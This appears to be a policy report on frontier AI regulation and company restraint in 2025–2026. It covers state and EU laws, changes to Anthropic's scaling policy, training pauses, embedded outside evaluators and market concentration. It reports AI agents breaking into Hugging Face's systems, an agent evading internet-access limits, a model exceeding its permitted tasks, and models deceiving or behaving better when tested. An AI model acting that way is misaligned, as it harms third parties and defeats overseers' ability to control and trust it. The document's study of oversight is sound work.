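The European Union developed its rules separately. Its AI Act, which negotiators agreed on in December 2023, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice of July 2025 describes how they can do this, including by writing a safety framework. Signing the code is optional, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

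California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Their work led to SB 53, which he signed a year later. It requires large developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework" (CalMatters). Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, while technology trade associations opposed it.

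New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. In her memorandum, she criticized its "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The version she signed in March 2026 closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

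The rewrite also changed who has to comply. The original bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final law uses California's test, which places the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that spends $200 million on training a model but has little revenue would have had to comply with the original bill in full, but the final law does not require it to have a framework.

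Illinois adopted the same template in July 2026 and added an annual audit by an independent third party. The bill passed the state's House unanimously with support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without a national standard. Like the cosmetics makers in the microbeads case, OpenAI preferred a federal law to a patchwork of state laws, but it told senators that aligned state laws could set a national direction.

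| Law | Full duties apply to | Additions to the framework | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ calculations | Duty to judge the risks acceptable before going ahead (signatories) | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and revenue over $500 million | Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
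| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Annual independent audit, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with the framework and audit from January 2028 |

Dougherty reports that New York also requires one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins (2026) find no audit duty in either of the earlier state laws.

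The American penalties are tiny for a large developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $3 million, or about 80 minutes' revenue, for a repeat offence in Illinois. The state laws will depend more on embarrassment than on fines to make developers comply, and the published audit reports may matter more than either.

Two other California bills concern who checks AI developers. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm. This resembles the Forest Stewardship Council's model, except that certified developers would gain an advantage in court instead of a label. AB 1405, as it stood that year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence.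 Illinois will need such auditors by 2028, and few organisations do this work now.

### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research institute, describes the changes clause by clause. The new version removed Anthropic's earlier commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It also moved the strongest protections, including security against theft by states, from Anthropic's commitments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, but it kept the safeguards already in use.

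In exchange, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some unreleased ones. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding.

In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. The thresholds were vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available before it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but they were not persuaded when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one. The highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to put in place alone. A report by the research organisation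 RAND had concluded that the strongest level of security, meant to withstand the most capable states, was "currently not possible".

Anthropic gave up the promise mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is the argument from competitive replacement, with the further claim that the competitors who take the developer's place do more harm than it would. Anthropic had ruled out this excuse in a footnote in 2023. By its own account the situation "has not yet arisen", so the promise was still untested when Anthropic dropped it.

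Anthropic had in fact loosened the promise earlier. According to Williams and Freund, the second version let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI gave itself similar room in April 2025. The new policy states the condition openly. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could automate the work of a large, top-tier research team:

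- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then match them, and delay until it does.

Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and the case most people had in mind when they read the original promise. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which was always true. The latest version, 3.4, dates from July 2026 and keeps both conditions.

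In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and had broken promises that people had based important decisions on. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that companies that had copied its policy would now weaken theirs without disclosing more. They also said that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

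They ended up more favourable, mainly because they thought the roadmap and the Risk Reports added useful transparency and partly made up for the lost promise. Losing the promise also worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely. A company that must stop when it declares that a threshold has been crossed has a reason not to declare it, and an honest weak promise may be better than a strong one that distorts the company's judgement. This is a persuasive criticism of the old policy, but it does not show that the old promise was worthless, since breaking it in public would have embarrassed Anthropic, and a real pause would have been strong evidence that the danger was serious.

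### Following a framework and having to stop

If a model becomes good enough to help an amateur make a biological weapon, a developer with a duty to publish a framework must tell the public how it tests for this ability. If the developer must also follow the framework, it breaks the law by releasing the model without a safeguard that the framework requires. A duty to stop would forbid the release until the risk was low enough, whatever the framework contained.

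The American laws impose the first two duties. Under the bill text of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it defines its own danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its models from theft and how it reviews all this before a release. None of the topics is a rule on when to stop. The California and New York laws have substantially the same core requirements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

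A developer that promises in its framework to pause would therefore have to keep that promise, but only while it remains in the framework. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers also have an incentive to promise only the minimum, because any further promise gives the state more to sue them for. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its framework fully and still release something risky. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise notes that the auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards. Responsible Care had the same weakness after it introduced certification.

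California's law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its promise, and the law did not prevent the change. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can rewrite the more ambitious policy without changing the one the state enforces.

The European code keeps more of what Anthropic removed. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to hold it back or restrict it. They write most of the criteria themselves, so a developer can set a lenient test, but a regulator can question the result and the fines are large. Of the rules now in force, the code is probably the closest to a duty to stop.

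New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2025. Like California's SB 1047, it would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators seem to have dropped that ban when they replaced much of the text with language from California's SB 53.

### Whether the laws copied the companies

In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic claims some credit for the laws. It writes that the principles behind the voluntary policies "helped to inform" early regulation, and that its own policy was meant to encourage exactly this kind of rigorous transparency rule. Williams and Freund, who have less reason to favor the company, call the companies' frameworks a foundation for the laws in California, New York and Europe. The texts partly support this. Several of the ten topics in the Illinois bill have a counterpart in Anthropic's 2023 policy, including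 the tiers of thresholds, and the first topic calls for developers to incorporate "industry-consensus best practices".

The idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which introduced it in 2023. Anthropic thanked the group for substantial advice in the first version of its policy. That version also refers to emerging policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States, and notes that many of its safeguards for existing models overlapped with commitments that companies had made to the White House that July. The British government was asking developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and advocated "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomes the British position as if the two had arrived at it separately. OpenAI's framework, published a month after the summit, could have been a response to Anthropic,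 the British government or both.

Legislators also responded to pressures other than company frameworks. The European Parliament voted for duties on the largest models in June 2023, three months before Anthropic published its framework. SB 1047 reached California's Senate in February 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the bill's official sponsors were three advocacy groups: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. New York and Illinois then copied California's law more than they copied any company's framework.

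Even without Anthropic's policy, the public alarm that followed ChatGPT would probably have produced some law on advanced AI. Another developer would probably have published a framework within months, since METR was offering the idea and the British government was asking for one. Company practice had more influence on what the laws required. Legislators in California and New York each passed a bill with a rule on when developers must hold a model back, and both governors objected. The final laws instead required developers to write down and follow the kind of policy that the leading ones already had. As with baby bottles, the law went about as far as the industry had, though here some legislators had wanted to go further.

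Support from the companies that already complied must have helped. The two most prominent developers backed Illinois's audit bill, which made the trade group's complaint that the rules were unworkable harder to believe. Illinois also tried to protect the audits from a weaker federal rule. Its law lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

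## Pauses, outside evaluators and restricted releases at AI companies in 2026

State laws mostly hold AI developers to what they have already promised, so in 2026 any further restraint had to come from the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restricted access to models with strong hacking ability. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training, mainly after their systems had misbehaved. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its own staff, and OpenAI's chief executive made the same promise that day. The programme OpenAI started in November fell well short of that promise. Anthropic's biggest sacrifice was a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. The delay became public only on 30 November, and no rival is known to have matched it by early December.

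### Restricted releases

In April Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability. The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, later cited the model as evidence that the state laws Anthropic had backed no longer went far enough. He called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and for an agency that could block a dangerous model, much as the American aviation regulator inspects aircraft before they fly.

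On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later OpenAI began giving selected customers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and ordinary subscribers were to get it within days. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first.

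Limits on hacking are therefore becoming normal among the leading developers, but they probably cost little revenue, because most customers want help with writing, programming or office work. Anthropic's decision in April to hold back a whole model cost more. It isn't clear that the others were following Anthropic. OpenAI had already treated a model it released in February as a high hacking risk, and any company whose product helped criminals break into a bank could expect lawsuits and angry governments.

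### Pauses after incidents

In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. Most of the year's pauses followed these or later problems:

| Made public | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
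| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks | Its own incidents, most likely |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it had more safeguards | An agent got around limits on internet access |
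| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI describes its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

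Anthropic's August pause came within weeks of OpenAI's, but this is poor evidence that one company's restraint led the other to pause, because each had an incident to deal with. A company whose agents have just attacked another business would find it hard to continue as before. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also partly quality control, since few businesses would buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop work for a few weeks and survive, which made later calls to slow down harder to dismiss as impractical.

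### Amodei's plan for slowing down

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted every developer to act as if the attack had been its own.

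People had proposed a pause as early as 2023, and Amodei thought it had made little sense then. The models were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong, so companies would not have known what to do with the extra time. Current models do deceive, cheat and hack, and he believed that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger. He did not propose to halt training. His plan had three steps:

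1. Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
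3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, which would be hard to verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and asked governments to require those rivals to do the same. This meant giving up some secrecy and some control over what the public learned about the company, a smaller sacrifice than halting training. But the other steps depend on this one, because a company will not slow down in return for a competitor's promise that nobody can check. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

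He also wanted to keep China from using a slowdown to catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supported limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, along with better protection against model theft. Because laws take time, he urged companies to start setting voluntary standards together while governments worked on legislation.

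Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why the usual method of having outsiders test a finished model shortly before release is inadequate. A dangerous model may do harm while the company is still using it internally, as happened in the Hugging Face case. Safety also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot see by questioning a model. And a model may notice it is being tested and behave better. Apollo Research sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the July attack supports its main point.

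### What the rivals and governments said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed Amodei's call too, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release would not stop a model from causing trouble inside the company.

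Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less supportive. He said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Of the four main rivals, only OpenAI made a specific promise.

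President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. With both governments opposed, the second and third steps of Amodei's proposal had little chance in the short run, which left the companies with only the first.

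The companies' own employees also put pressure on them. Staff at AI companies published an open letter about the risks, and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning shortly before Amodei's essay. Amodei relies on employees to spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in it.

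This resembles the pressure that shoppers put on StarKist, except that it comes from a few thousand skilled engineers. It could work quickly because AI companies compete hard for the same people. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that recruits may cite the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters. Amodei's account is also the only evidence for the effect, and he has an incentive to believe it.

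### The White House accord

The Trump administration, having refused to slow AI, did endorse voluntary checks. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of checks:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
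2. An internal team confirms that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The one-page text accepts that governments may in time "codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it is not a law and nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump said, according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*.

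The accord requires each company to bring in an outsider, which is more than Responsible Care required in its first decade. Companies that had promised nothing comparable in response to Amodei also signed it. Meta signed it despite having refused to sign the European code of practice. But the accord does not mention giving outsiders the kind of access an employee has. Amodei's idea had spread to six companies in seventeen days but lost its most demanding part, as Anthropic's promise to pause had earlier.

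### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about their trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic then became more flexible.

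Six METR employees got office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto the findings but can insist on narrow redactions, and METR may object to these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

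Six people is a small team for a company of this size. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. His firm sells security services, but the comparison is fair because Amodei had made it himself. Anthropic also chose its own evaluator, which banks cannot do.

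Even so, the arrangement seems to be more than symbolic. In November, METR published findings that help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This was sensitive news for Anthropic, which was selling shares to the public that month.

### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI took longer. On 22 September it published principles for outside assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before anyone made them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

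Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems.

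The outside evaluators face considerable limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI itself admits in a footnote that METR's work will be narrower than METR had proposed.

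OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. This is reasonable for a pilot, but it falls well short of what Altman promised in September.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing strong partners. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord gave Meta and xAI a duty they had not accepted before, but if he is right, it also gave OpenAI a weaker promise to measure itself against. He thinks neither company has provided full employee-like access, because both have trade secrets to protect.

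Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced a comparable programme as of early December. All three have promised under the accord to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord sets no deadline.

### Anthropic's delay

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and make it behave more reliably, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also paused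 the general release of new leading models.

Amodei stressed that no incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would have used up nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's weakened policy does not seem to have required the delay, since Amodei's description of the race implies that the company was not clearly ahead.

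Other facts make the sacrifice look smaller. Anthropic continued research on a smaller scale, and fixing its own security holes benefits the company. It had released two new models earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, so the pause in releases was at most a few weeks old. Anthropic's shares rose by 5–8% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because Amodei had also written that Claude was speeding up the company's work on replacing outside software. The shares of several software companies fell.

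Anthropic also began a trial rule that any model more advanced than its predecessors must wait 14 days before it helps to improve the next generation. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. The effect depends on how much faster research goes with the new model. If researchers keep using the old model while they wait, the next model arrives later by

delay = *W* × (1 − 1/*k*),

where *W* is the waiting period in days and *k* is the speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one. Suppose *k* is 1.5. A 14-day wait then delays the next model by about 5 days, and a 90-day wait by 30. Anthropic's version hardly slows anything down, though it gives people two weeks to study a model before it starts to shape its successor.

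It is too early to say whether rivals will follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This is only weak evidence that Google ignored Anthropic's example, because Anthropic had not yet told anyone about the delay. The delay therefore could not have influenced rivals for most of its first month.

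### What Anthropic wants the law to require

Amodei's second essay proposes legislation based on five principles, several of which Anthropic says it has begun to follow:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they train a leading model or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies, or testers they approve, would audit models and could block dangerous ones.
- Evaluators would work inside each company.
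- A waiting period would prevent models from improving their successors without human involvement.
- Models would have to meet safety standards that rise with their abilities.

The proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made the critics' favourite argument, that companies that can afford large legal teams will write the rules and shut everyone else out. This is the theory of raising rivals' costs, and the proposal would burden any company that tried to catch up.

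Some of its clauses would burden Anthropic at least as much as other companies. A waiting period most hurts the companies whose research AI speeds up most, and METR's figure suggests that Anthropic is one of them. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress. A company that cared only about beating its competitors would more likely ask for protection from lawsuits and a single lenient federal rule.

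Others think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

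## Which of the historical conditions frontier AI shares

Frontier AI shares most of the conditions under which restraint spread in other industries, but mainly for kinds of restraint that require little sacrifice. A leading company gives up little by publishing a safety policy, admitting outside evaluators or keeping hacking abilities from the public, and rivals have copied each of these at least in part. A long halt to training would require a far greater sacrifice. It would also achieve less if one company did it alone, because Chinese developers and makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind.

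### Eight conditions from the cases

In the table, a case counts against a condition if restraint failed to spread although the condition held, or spread without it.

| Condition | Cases for it | Cases against it | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A substitute existed or was near | CFC sprays and solvents; oil, which had none | Gun locks were easy to fit, but no rival followed Smith & Wesson | For some dangers |
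| Restraint cost the mover little | Tuna; BP's target for its own operations | CVS could afford to drop cigarettes, but its rivals kept them | Yes, except for long pauses |
| Few producers held most of the market | Tuna canners, CFC makers | Pharmacy chains; Responsible Care, which had over 100 members | Yes, with close followers |
| Buyers could insist | Tuna, timber, fish; gun buyers, who insisted on the opposite | Refrigerator makers waited for their CFC suppliers to change | On reliability only |
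| Outsiders could check | Observers on tuna boats | Responsible Care spread without checks, though it cut no pollution | Partly |
| A visible event alarmed the public | The dolphin film, the ozone hole | BP's Macondo spill did not reduce oil output | Yes |
| A law was already likely | CFC sprays, microbeads | DuPont began making PFOA while the EPA was investigating related chemicals | For transparency, not for limits on training |
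| Foreign rivals could be bound | The Montreal Protocol; oil, where OPEC stayed free | American spray makers switched without a treaty | Not yet |

Adding up the rows would not give a useful score, because these are the famous cases and several conditions usually held at once, so it is hard to tell which ones mattered. CVS is the most instructive exception, because following it would have cost its two main rivals money and nobody was pressing them. The cost to the firms that have to follow is what matters, and a rich first mover can easily misjudge it.

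### What each kind of restraint costs

A safety framework takes some of a developer's staff time, and using evaluators requires it to spend some money and give up some secrecy. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes to Anthropic.

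Halting training is more expensive, and the cost grows with the length of the halt. Suppose a six-week delay let rivals take customers worth 5% of Anthropic's revenue over the following year, a figure invented for illustration. Anthropic would lose $3.25 billion, about sixteen times the yearly payment to Accenture. The real loss from so short a delay may be close to zero, but a company that delayed for six months could lose its place among the leaders.

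Some restraint is in a firm's commercial interest, as David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, argued in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that developers could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid models that act without permission. He thought that, after the Hugging Face attack, giving up some power for reliability was "simply good business".

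### How concentrated the market is

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

Estimates of the index for AI depend on what researchers count. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses requests sent through OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many companies' models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) follows market shares since 2023, when the index stood at 4,558. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) gives shares of business use through APIs, the connections that let firms build a model into their own software. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise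 AI arms race*, from the investment firm a16z, reports what large companies' technology chiefs spend. The last two sources give only the leading shares, so the index values calculated from them are minimums.

| Measure | Source | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter requests, July 2026 | Akimitsu | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Language-model market, early 2025 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | 2,290 | 4.4 |
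| Business use through APIs | *The Inference Bottleneck* | At least 2,049 | At most 4.9 |
| Business spending on models | a16z | At least 3,136 | At most 3.2 |
| Advanced chip packaging | Akimitsu | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Akimitsu | About 10,000 | 1 |

Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic, but OpenRouter probably attracts developers who compare prices. Business spending is a better guide to the income that restraint would put at risk, and most of it goes to three companies. Anthropic has 32% of business use through APIs, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. The three biggest American tuna canners held a similar combined share in 1990.

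The chip industry is far more concentrated than the model market. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another does about 90% of the advanced packaging. Governments can therefore use limits on chip sales to restrain developers who would never agree to restrain themselves.

### How fast others could replace what a leader withholds

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, because open models do worse on private tests that their developers have not seen. If that applied to Epoch's index, the real gap would be nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months.

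These gaps limit what a leader gains by withholding an ability. If only one company could provide a dangerous hacking tool and it never released the tool, attackers could still download an equivalent about six and a half months later, or get one sooner if another closed developer released something similar. The delay would still be useful, because software makers could fix their products in the meantime. But open-weight models are already catching up with older closed models. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 each.

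If all the closed developers stopped training and the open ones kept their pace, the open ones would catch up in about four months on Epoch's index. But the open developers might slow down too, since some of their models learn from the output of stronger closed models. Catching up would also matter commercially. Cloutier and colleagues consider the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

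Large companies have so far been slow to switch to open models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, more than a third of the firms in the a16z survey preferred closed models, partly because of data security. That survey predates the models Cloutier and colleagues describe.

### What customers and insurers demand

Business customers have the means to insist on safety. In the a16z survey, 78% of companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both and could presumably move work between the two. Business customers also care about what they call safety. Willison (2024) quotes a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which 46% of firms gave security and safety as a reason for changing models, slightly more than gave price.

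Those firms were most likely thinking of leaked data and wrong answers. A bank loses money if its AI agent deletes records, but it loses no more than anyone else if a stranger uses the same model to design a virus. Similarly, Responsible Care may have reduced accidents but not pollution. Customers will probably push AI developers to make agents that follow instructions, and leave protection against terrorists to governments.

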